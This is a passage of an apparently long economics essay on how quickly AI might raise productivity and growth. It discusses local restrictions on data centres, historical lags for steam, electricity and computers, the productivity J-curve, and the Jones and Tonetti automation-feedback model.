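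Larger governments have also restricted data centres. McKinsey reports that in July New York's governor signed the first statewide freeze on permits for large data centres. Texas told its environmental regulator to halt data centre permits on 21 September. Goldman Sachs, cited by Stanciuc, estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres have about 45% of planned American capacity. McKinsey also reports that community opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, as many as in the whole of 2025.

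A rough calculation suggests that the restrictions would delay the AI boom rather than stop it. If they left total capacity 45% below plan, and capacity still doubled every year, it would reach any given level about ten months late. Developers could also move some projects to other states or countries. The delay would be longer if the restrictions kept spreading, because capacity would then grow more slowly.

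Each town has good reason to refuse even if the country as a whole would gain. About one in 17,000 Americans lives in Piqua. If a data centre brought $1 billion a year in benefits, spread evenly across the country, Piqua's residents would together receive about $59,000, or $3 each. They would gain more than that from jobs and property taxes, but they would also bear all of the noise. A developer could offer to share the gains with residents. For example, 5% of the cost of Meta's project would come to $2,500 per resident. However, residents may not trust a company to keep its promises, and some of their objections can't be resolved with money.

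*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites an organiser in northern Florida who said that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door he knocked on. Other opponents worried about water and air pollution, which fall more heavily on communities of color, and wanted a real say in whether companies could build near their homes. GDP counts the electricity that a data centre buys but leaves out the quiet that its neighbours lose, and it rises when they pay a doctor to treat their asthma. It also leaves out the value of a dismissed driver's right to have a person review the case. A rule can therefore lower measured growth and still leave people better off. Other rules mainly protect professions from competition, and many do some of both.

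### The speed of institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such obstacles will determine how quickly AI affects the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires people, firms and laws to change. Although methods can improve in months, they argue that adoption is limited by how fast human institutions change and is likely to take decades for important tasks.

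They expect the most delay where mistakes can hurt people. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its developer, Epic, had reported good results, but when outside researchers tested it at one hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Hospitals that have had such an experience will reasonably want to test the next tool for longer.

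History gives this view some support. The Gradient cites work by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes during the twentieth century. Inventions were available to most countries long before most people in them could benefit. McKinsey's survey is also consistent with this view, since it found that firms had adopted AI far faster than they had reorganised around it.

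The record does not show that institutions always move at the same speed. Programmers need nobody's permission to use AI, and they have adopted it quickly. Regulators approved Covid vaccines in months because so many people would have died if they had delayed. If AI could offer gains as large and obvious in other fields, some institutions would probably move faster than they did for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where errors are dangerous, testing is slow and the benefits of hurrying are unclear, which is true of much of medicine but not much of software.

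### Can AI help people to coordinate?

AI might also reduce the cost of coordination. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly. Someone has to find a partner, agree on a price, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do all of this at very low cost. An agent can, for example, ask a thousand suppliers for quotes or start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead.

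Agents for the retailer and supplier in the table could cheaply draw up an agreement under which each firm has to switch only if the other does, which removes the risk of changing alone. With eleven suppliers, agents could negotiate eleven such agreements at once. Agents could also make practical some methods of matching people that economists have long favoured. These methods require everyone to rank hundreds of options, which people find exhausting, but an agent with information about their tastes could do it in seconds.

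There is some early evidence for this, mostly from hiring. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which job seekers had better outcomes when AI interviewed them than when people did, and another in which algorithmic help with writing applications significantly raised hiring rates. But they also warn that once anyone can easily send a tailored application, employers may receive so many that they have more trouble finding the right person. Firms could also make their prices harder to compare, as some did when the internet made searching easier. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether the overall effect will be good.

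Planning disputes could become congested in the same way. The Gradient quotes the journalist Callum Williams, who expects opponents of a building project to use AI to write a thousand-page objection in five minutes that somebody then has to answer. An AI agent can also only make agreements that its owner has the power to make, so it cannot bind a regulator or a town's voters.

Another way to coordinate is to bring more decisions under one owner. A company that owned both the retailer and the supplier could simply tell both to switch. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that there are limits to this, because nobody at the centre can know what people on the spot know, such as which lorry has room to spare today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that AI can record much of this local knowledge and process far more of it than any manager could. In their model, once local knowledge can be transferred,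 central ownership is sure to work better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of local branches, and K is the number that headquarters can track. λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies what a local manager's effort achieves, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. If there are 100 branches, headquarters can track 50 of them and α is 0.2, coordination has to make local effort about 2.4 times as productive. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

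Their evidence comes mostly from older information technology. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today, and firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger. Both findings are consistent with the model, but retailers also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper imports. None of this evidence measures the effects of AI.

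In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that knowledge could just as well flow the other way. Much of what makes a café chain work, such as marketing and supply contracts, is known at headquarters but not in the cafés. If AI gave an independent café owner the same skills, the owner could do without the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation challenge as teams without it. Either outcome would ease some coordination bottlenecks, since a very large firm has fewer outsiders to persuade and a very small firm has fewer colleagues to persuade.

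New firms can also bypass old ones that will not change, and the evidence for this is somewhat better. Besides the AI start-ups discussed in the previous section, Goldfarb points to online platforms such as Shopify, which let millions of small sellers use logistics and payment systems that only large retailers used to have. New firms can even get around legal barriers. Uber began operating in many cities without taxi licences, and legislators often wrote new rules to fit it. But Uber left Denmark in 2017 when a new law required its cars to have meters, and firms cannot open hospitals or nuclear power stations before they have permits.

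Finally, countries that delay may fall behind others, which would put pressure on their governments to relent. Comin and Mestieri's results suggest that slow adoption is costly over a century, but there is much less evidence that fear of falling behind changes policy within a few years. Stanciuc mentions polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. In Texas, which has some of the largest data centre projects in the country, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship in November after campaigning for a moratorium on new data centres.

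## Steam, electricity and computers: why earlier gains came late

People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy base that view mostly on earlier general-purpose technologies. Steam engines, electric motors and computers were all in commercial use long before they noticeably raised productivity. But the delays had different causes, only some of which apply to AI.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800 Britain still had more than three times as much water power as steam power, and steam did not catch up until 1830. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. His method, growth accounting, credits a technology with two effects. Workers have more of it to work with, which adds

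engines' share of national income × growth of engine power per worker

and engine power becomes cheaper, which saves its users money. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, stationary engines earned 2.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, which comes to 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period the annual cost of one horsepower fell by almost £4. Across 9.7 million horsepower, that saved 1.8% of GDP, or another 0.05 points a year.

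| Percentage points added to yearly growth | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam power per worker grew slightly faster in the late eighteenth century than a hundred years later. But steam added almost nothing to growth at first, because income from steam engines was only about a thousandth of national income. Steam's contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, when it accounted for roughly a third of the growth in output per worker, and about two-thirds of that came from railways.

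The peak came late mainly because the early engines were expensive to run. Watt's design used steam at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. In a Manchester textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so many mill owners kept their water wheels. High-pressure engines used far less coal but needed better boilers, which became available to textile mills in the 1840s. Around 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers then worked much harder on high-pressure engines. By 1870, the cost of one horsepower had fallen to £8 a year.

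Crafts does not measure wider effects, such as the larger factories that smoother engines made possible. He thinks these effects were negligible before 1850 and may have been important afterwards, so including them would probably make the estimated gains come even later.

Steam is therefore a poor example of firms failing to reorganise. Devine (1983) points out in *From Shafts to Wires* that manufacturers who switched from water to steam did not have to change much inside the factory. They were waiting for a better engine. The wait for better technology should be much shorter for AI. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell by about five-sixths between Watt's engine and the early twentieth century, while the IEA estimates that the energy needed for an AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

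### Electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At the time, a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts hanging from the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, a single breakdown could stop a whole floor, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

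Manufacturers moved to electricity in stages. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Later they put a motor on every machine and took the shafts down.

Grouping the machines typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. Manufacturers gained much more from having no shafts in the way. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, let in daylight, and extend a building without stopping production. According to reports that an engineering professor collected in 1901, output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so they may not be typical. In the terms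 of the previous section, the large motor was a point solution and the rearranged factory was a system solution.

Some engineers saw the benefits by 1901, but most factories took another 20 years to change. Devine gives several reasons. Toolmakers still built machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Cheap electricity was also scarce. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, and utilities with large steam turbines became the main suppliers only in the following decade. Few owners wanted to scrap working equipment, and one shoe factory in Maine was still using its shafts in 1962. The new layout therefore spread mainly through new factories.

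The table combines Devine's figures for electricity's share of the power that drove machinery with his productivity indexes for American manufacturing, rescaled so that 1899 is 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

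The electric share rose by about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour rose by 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second. We would expect this if the gains depended on how factories used electric motors and not just on how many they had. Output per unit of capital also recovered after falling for decades. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), David and Wright attribute the surge to the new electric factory, which saved fixed capital as well as labour. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, so a few industries cannot explain the surge.

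The timing does not prove that motors caused all of the gains. Nobody recorded how many factories had a motor on each machine, so Devine dates the switch to them from textbooks, engineers' debates and the spread of utilities. The United States also restricted immigration in the 1920s, which gave employers another reason to save labour, and mass-production methods were spreading too. But those methods benefited from machines that could be placed anywhere, so it may be impossible to separate their effect from that of motors.

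### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been buying computers since the 1950s and the first microprocessor was 16 years old, yet American productivity was growing more slowly than before 1973. Economists called this the Solow paradox.

Paul David answered Solow in *Computer And Dynamo* with the history of electricity. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery. An observer then could have complained as reasonably as Solow did that the electrical age was missing from the productivity statistics.

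American productivity growth picked up in about 1995. Crafts breaks it down for businesses outside farming, based on work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More computers, software and telecoms equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
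| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Information technology accounts for the whole acceleration. By this measure, computers were already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–90, more than steam ever did. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) therefore thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

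That conclusion depends on the method. Growth accounting assumes that a computer adds to output in proportion to what it earns its owner, so it cannot show whether firms were wasting much of their spending in the 1980s. It also counts any benefit from reorganising a firm under "everything else", along with all other influences on productivity. The flat third row therefore does not support the idea that firms learned to reorganise around computers in the late 1990s, but it does not rule it out either, because another influence on productivity may have worsened and offset the gain.

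Studies of individual firms support the idea better. Many early office computers were not networked, and people used them to type letters or keep accounts faster. Larger changes required networks and software that connected orders, stock and deliveries, as at Walmart. They also required managers willing to move decisions from one part of the company to another.

The surge lasted about nine years. By official figures, American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3% a year over the next decade. Syverson (2022), in the talk *The Productivity J-Curve*, showed that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, so the cause was probably not specific to the United States. Computers seem to have raised the level of output substantially, but they raised its growth rate only while they were spreading.

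### What was missing

| | Steam in Britain | Electricity in US factories | Computers in US firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap supply | High-pressure engines, after 1850 | Power from large utilities, in the 1910s | Prices fell quickly from the start |
| Complementary inventions | Better boilers, railways | Machines built for their own motors | Networks, business software |
| New layouts | Few needed in mills | Machines in the order of the work | New divisions of decisions within and between firms |
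| Skills | Boilermaking, theory of heat | Engineers who could plan a factory around motors | Programming, managing with live data |
| Replacement of old equipment | Water wheels that still paid | Shafts and steam engines that still worked | Older systems and paper records |
| Fastest gains | 1850–70 | 1920s | 1995–2004 |

Steam's gains came late mainly because steam power was slow to become cheap, which was hardly an obstacle for computers. New layouts mattered a great deal for electricity but little for steam. Because the three delays had different causes, they can't be averaged as if they were repeated measurements of the same thing. AI most resembles computers, because it gets cheaper quickly but firms have to change how they work to get much out of it.

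### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort the statistics. Statisticians count a machine that a firm buys as investment, which is part of output. If employees then spend a year redesigning their work around the machine, statisticians count their hours as input but mostly miss what they have produced. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), the paper behind Syverson's talk, works out how this affects measured productivity.

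Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around a new system. From the third year, all 100 make goods again, and the system adds $500,000 a year to the firm's output.

| Year | People reorganising | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Productivity with reorganisation counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
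| Before | 0 | $10m | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | $9m | 90 | 100 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | $10.5m | 105 | 100 |

The last column treats the reorganisation as an investment of $1 million a year for two years, which leaves the firm with an asset worth $2 million. The extra $500,000 is then a 25% return on that asset. The firm is no more efficient than before, just as it would be no more efficient if it had bought a $2 million machine with the same return. But measured productivity first falls 10% short and later overshoots by 5%, and a graph of it looks a little like the letter J. (If the new system also made the firm more efficient, the later figures in both columns would be higher.)

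In a whole economy, firms reorganise at different times, so the size of the error depends on how fast the hidden spending is growing. If the stock of ordinary capital is constant, the error in measured TFP growth is roughly

(hidden capital's earnings as a share of output × growth of hidden capital) − (hidden investment as a share of output × growth of hidden investment)

Suppose firms spend 2% of output on reorganising, and this spending grows by 30% a year. Past reorganisations earn them 1% of output, and the stock of these grows by 20% a year. The earnings raise measured growth by 0.2 percentage points a year (1% × 20%), while the spending lowers it by 0.6 points (2% × 30%), so measured growth is 0.4 points too low. When the spending levels off, the 0.6-point reduction disappears and measured growth becomes too high, even though underlying growth has not changed.

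Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company's software at several times what it cost, the company has probably also invested in other things, such as trained staff or better procedures. After adjusting for the hidden investment that goes with computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of American TFP was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. This method can overstate hidden investment, because share prices also rise when a company gains market power or when investors are too optimistic.

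Even if the J-curve is right, it explains little or none of the slowdown after 2004. An earlier draft put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 13 years, while growth in output per hour had fallen by about 1.5 points. The correction also raises growth before 2004, which further reduces how much of the slowdown it can explain.

### AI in American factories

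The theory assumes that reorganisation is worth its cost from the start and that statisticians don't count its value. Evidence from manufacturing suggests that true productivity can also fall. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 establishments and found that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. This was before ChatGPT, so the technology was mostly machine vision, forecasting software and similar tools.

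*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that links such surveys to business results, compares plants with similar equipment, staff and management. Total factor productivity (TFP) was 1.3% lower when AI use was one standard deviation higher. Tracking the same firms from 2012 to 2017 instead shows a loss of about 2%.

A different method gives a much larger loss: 44% across plants of all ages. It compares plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not, and assumes that this expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. The result applies to plants that would have adopted AI only if they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample. McElheran and colleagues do not consider it representative. It also depends on managers' answers, which may change once they have tried AI. The same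 method implies that one standard deviation more AI would eliminate an average plant's profit, so the smaller estimates are a better guide to the typical loss.

Other findings help show what went wrong. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked well, such as making sure shop-floor workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues put the loss at older plants at 68% and calculate that abandoning these practices could account for about half of it. These results rely on the same method as the 44% figure, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

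Firms that were already using AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker. This fits the later part of the J-curve, but the comparison leaves out firms that closed, and the data do not show whether or when the average adopter recovers its losses.

### How far AI resembles the earlier technologies

The best argument for the comparison is that most firms have not yet reorganised, as McKinsey's survey found. A company that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory that put one large motor on its old shafts.

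Jones suggests that each great invention only kept growth from falling below 2% a year. The computer figures are consistent with this, because everything other than information technology added just 0.64 percentage points a year to growth in 1996–2001. Growth would not necessarily have been that low without computers, since firms would have spent the money on something else. Crafts warns that growth accounting cannot measure how much slower growth would have been.

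AI needs less new equipment in each workplace than electrification did. Giving every machine its own motor took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in groups, and often required a new building. An office worker who already has a computer needs only a subscription to use AI. Most of the new equipment is in data centres, and a few companies pay for it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested $412 billion in 2025, or about 1.3% of US GDP, according to a Federal Reserve note described by TechInformed. This advantage largely disappears in physical work, where workplaces would need new equipment such as robots.

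AI can also supply some of its own complementary inputs. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers, free of charge, to explain how to use them. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's old records, train the staff and suggest a new workflow on the day the firm subscribes. But founders in the start-up experiment described earlier had leading AI models and still gained from studying how other firms had reorganised. Better models may make such lessons unnecessary, but they will not make an owner willing to scrap equipment that still works or a department willing to give up its authority.

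### Speed of adoption

AI has reached people faster. A national survey found that 39.4% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI about two years after ChatGPT launched (Delcid, Gao and Jeon, *Harvard Crimson*, 2024).

| Technology | Counted from | How far it had spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam engines in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | As much power as water after 61 years |
| Electric motors in US factories | First factory use, 1883 | Under 5% of factory power after 16 years, 53% after 36 |
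| Personal computers in the US | First mass-market product | 20% of people after three years |
| Internet in the US | Opening to general use | 20% of people after two years |
| Generative AI in the US | ChatGPT, 2022 | 39% of adults under 65 after two years |

The rows measure different things, however. The figures for steam and electricity are shares of all the power in use, whereas AI use is measured by counting people, including those who ask a chatbot for only one recipe. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), who ran the AI survey, found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that overall use of generative AI had spread faster than personal computers or the internet, but use at work only about as fast as the personal computer. In late 2024, 27% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week, and 10% used it every workday.

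Use has grown since then. By the second quarter of 2026, 54.8% of working-age adults used generative AI outside work, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. How much firms use it is harder to judge. The Federal Reserve note puts adoption at 18% of American firms, but at 78% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms have adopted first. The weighted figure counts all employees of an adopting firm, including those who don't use AI. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, which covers businesses in and around Missouri, 34% said that only a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly.

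Fast adoption gets equipment to firms sooner, but they still have to reorganise their work around it. Electric motors supplied a quarter of factory power in 1909, but output per hour grew slowly for another decade.

### Reading a date from three cases

The apparent shortening of the delay, from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and perhaps 25 for computers, depends on where one starts counting. People sometimes cite this trend to predict that AI's delay will be shorter still. The surge of 1995 came 44 years after the first commercial computers in the United States, 24 years after the microprocessor and 14 years after the IBM personal computer. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the same intervals would put AI's surge in 2066, 2046 or 2036. Counted from the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, the 14-year interval has already passed.

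Historians also chose these cases because the technologies eventually raised productivity. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to transform the whole economy, and it did not. Disappointing early figures are therefore compatible with both a J-curve and a technology that never raises productivity much. Signs of hidden investment, such as staff moving into redesign work, followed by better results at the firms that made it, would suggest a J-curve.

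The histories of steam, electricity and computers are most useful for judging how existing firms will adopt AI over the next decade or so. They are much less useful for judging an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, because those technologies took over only some tasks. People still did the rest, including inventing new machines and deciding where to use them. How long AI takes to speed up growth depends partly on how soon it can do that work too.

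## How quickly the bottlenecks could give way

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Halving the tasks that people still do would take another 40 years at that pace, but less than four at ten times the pace.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from a March 2026 draft, in which they warn that the numbers may change. They issued a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November 2026, so some of these figures may be out of date.

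### What machines have added since 1950

A firm usually replaces a worker with a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The savings grow afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. If a task costs $100 either way today, and the machine improves by 3.6% a year while the worker does not improve, the machine will do the task for about $49 in 20 years.

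Jones and Tonetti build this into a formula:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' yearly improvement − people's yearly improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity, such as better management. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the average figures are

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

So the machines' advantage accounted for practically all of the growth. This result leaves out people's gains from better education, which the official data had already removed. Jones and Tonetti think that today's graduates, without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing essays than graduates were in 1950.

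They then calculate what would have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950 but had still improved as fast as they really did. Work that machines already did would have become almost free, and all other work would have held output back. By 2023 capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, instead of the actual 42%. With so small a share, the machines' advantage would have added almost nothing to growth, and TFP growth over the period would have been at least 87% lower.

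The computer industry would have lost only 20% of its TFP growth if automation there had stopped in 1987. Machines in the industry improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, but the baseline also grew by about 9% a year, so much of the industry's growth came from sources other than machines replacing workers.

### An automation rate from ChatGPT

The 1.7% automation rate is the weakest part of this evidence. No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in each decade, such as 10% or 35%. In their January 2026 draft, they called this the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

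The rate matters because automation lets the same workforce concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this raises the productivity of labour by

x / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% would raise the productivity of labour in this sense by 2.4% a year. It actually rose by 2.3% a year, which leaves −0.1% for the baseline. If the true automation rate was half as high, automation accounts for only 1.2% a year and the baseline for the other 1.1%. The machines' estimated advantage over people then falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

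An error of that size is plausible. The rate would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, and two people could easily disagree by that much about the share of factory management, for example, that computers have taken over. The estimate also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first.

The figure of 87% also depends on σ. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. Machines have clearly improved faster than people, but the size of their contribution is still very uncertain.

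### Two simulated futures

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on research. New ideas make machines better at every task, so machines become cheaper than people at some of them. Firms automate those tasks and output rises. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, so higher output leads to more research and more ideas. The cycle then repeats, with each remaining task harder for machines than the last.

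The simulation starts in 2020 and has two main versions. In one, machines keep the advantage they have had in private business as a whole. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry.

| | As in past private business | As in the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
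| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income in 2040 compared with a 2% trend | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Income in 2060 compared with a 2% trend | 13% higher | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The two later figures in the first column are slightly inconsistent. To be 13% ahead by 2060, growth would have to average about 2.3% over 40 years, and if it kept accelerating, it would pass 2.5% well before 2075. Either way, the effect is small enough that a person could fail to notice it during the first half of the period.

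The second column starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, but no such lasting jump occurred. Its dates are better read as years counted from whenever machines in general start to improve as fast as computers have. On that reading, income becomes infinite (or reaches some limit outside the model) a little under 40 years after that point. The case is also less extreme than "Moore's Law Everywhere", its label in Jones's slides, because it leaves out the 9% baseline that supplied most of the computer industry's growth.

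Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. Machines may take over all of them, may never manage 3% of them, or may approach full automation without reaching it. In the slow version, the three paths look the same for 75 years, so whether machines can ever do the last tasks, such as running a kindergarten class, barely affects growth this century. In the fast version, it determines growth by the 2050s. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection.

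The results have changed with each draft.

| | January draft | March draft | Jones's slides, May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past pattern: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past pattern: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer pattern: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13% |

The slow version has been fairly stable, but the fast version is much more sensitive, as one would expect when small differences compound. Its March and May figures for income in 2050 differ by a factor of three.

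### How strong the feedback is

Whether growth explodes in the model depends on Φ, the further percentage rise in output that eventually follows a 1% rise. When output rises by 1%, the economy does 1% more research, which eventually adds a third of a per cent to the stock of ideas, the same ratio as in the first section. Under the past pattern, those ideas raise output by another 0.95%, so Φ is 0.95. If machines improve like computers, the same ideas raise output by another 2.06%, so Φ is 2.06.

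The formula is

Φ = λ/β × (people's response + s/(1 − s) × machines' response)

The two responses are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improve people and machines at their tasks, 0.5 for people and 4.13 for machines under the past pattern, or 9.96 for machines under the computer pattern. Capital's long-run share of income, s, is a little over 36%, so s/(1 − s) is about 0.57. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the extra machines people build when output rises. Under the past pattern, the result is one third of 0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13, or 0.95.

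With Φ below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate of

population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

At Φ = 0.95 and population growth of 1%, that rate is 19% a year, though the economy takes centuries to get near it. At Φ = 0.9, it would be only 9%. If capital's long-run share were 38% instead of 36%, Φ would exceed 1 and growth would explode. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share had already reached 42% in 2023. So we can't tell from the model whether the past pattern eventually leads to an explosion.

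For anyone alive today, it hardly matters. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the number of years until an explosion:

1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

A capital share of 42% would make Φ about 1.16, and an economy growing at 2% would then explode in roughly 300 years. The same formula gives 23 years for the computer pattern. The explosion takes longer in the full simulation because the weak links have to be overcome first.

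Φ also has an approximate form that uses only measured quantities:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

When people improve by 0.5% a year and total output grows by 3%, the effects of σ and the automation rate are easy to compare.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85% (half of ChatGPT's estimate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
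| 1.7% (private business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Changing the automation rate moves Φ more than changing σ does. At σ = 0.5, an automation rate of 1.7% implausibly implies that everything apart from automation lowered productivity by 0.9% a year for seven decades. If σ is that high, automation was probably slower than ChatGPT estimated, and Φ under the past pattern is again around 1 or lower. Past growth therefore limits how much a higher σ can raise the forecast on its own. For growth to be much faster, machines have to take over tasks much faster than they did in the past.

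### Why the past may be a poor guide

The computer industry data end in 2017 and the private business data in 2023, so neither covers the AI agents that now do whole jobs in software. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a critique of the January draft, Dominic Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. He also argues that inventors would aim at bottlenecks, and suggests several things a newer model should include.

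Coey would add to Jones and Tonetti's model a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. In the model, each task is a little harder to automate than the one before, but an AI system that has learned one office job can often learn the next with little further development. Firms can also run as many copies of the system as they have chips for.

Automating cognitive work quickly could raise growth a lot, but perhaps only once. Suppose AI took over the cognitive half of human work in ten years instead of 40. If the displaced workers moved to the physical half, output would rise by 48% at σ = 0.3, as calculated earlier, which would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. Growth would then fall back unless robots were ready to take over the physical half.

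Coey also doubts that research will keep working as it has. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results or choose better experiments, and either would raise the ratio λ/β. If the ratio rose from a third to a half, Φ under the past pattern would rise from 0.95 to 1.43. That is enough for an explosion, but by the rough formula above, the explosion would still be more than a century away.

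Finally, the model has a single stock of ideas, so progress in AI cannot speed up AI more than it speeds up farming. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

Aiming research at a bottleneck also doesn't guarantee a quick result. Jones's example is the self-driving car. In 2005 several driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by the US military's research agency. Companies have since spent billions of dollars on the problem, but more than 20 years after the race, people still drive almost all cars. The strong incentive makes this a good example, although much of the work was done before AI systems could learn as generally as they do now.

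### A singularity within six years

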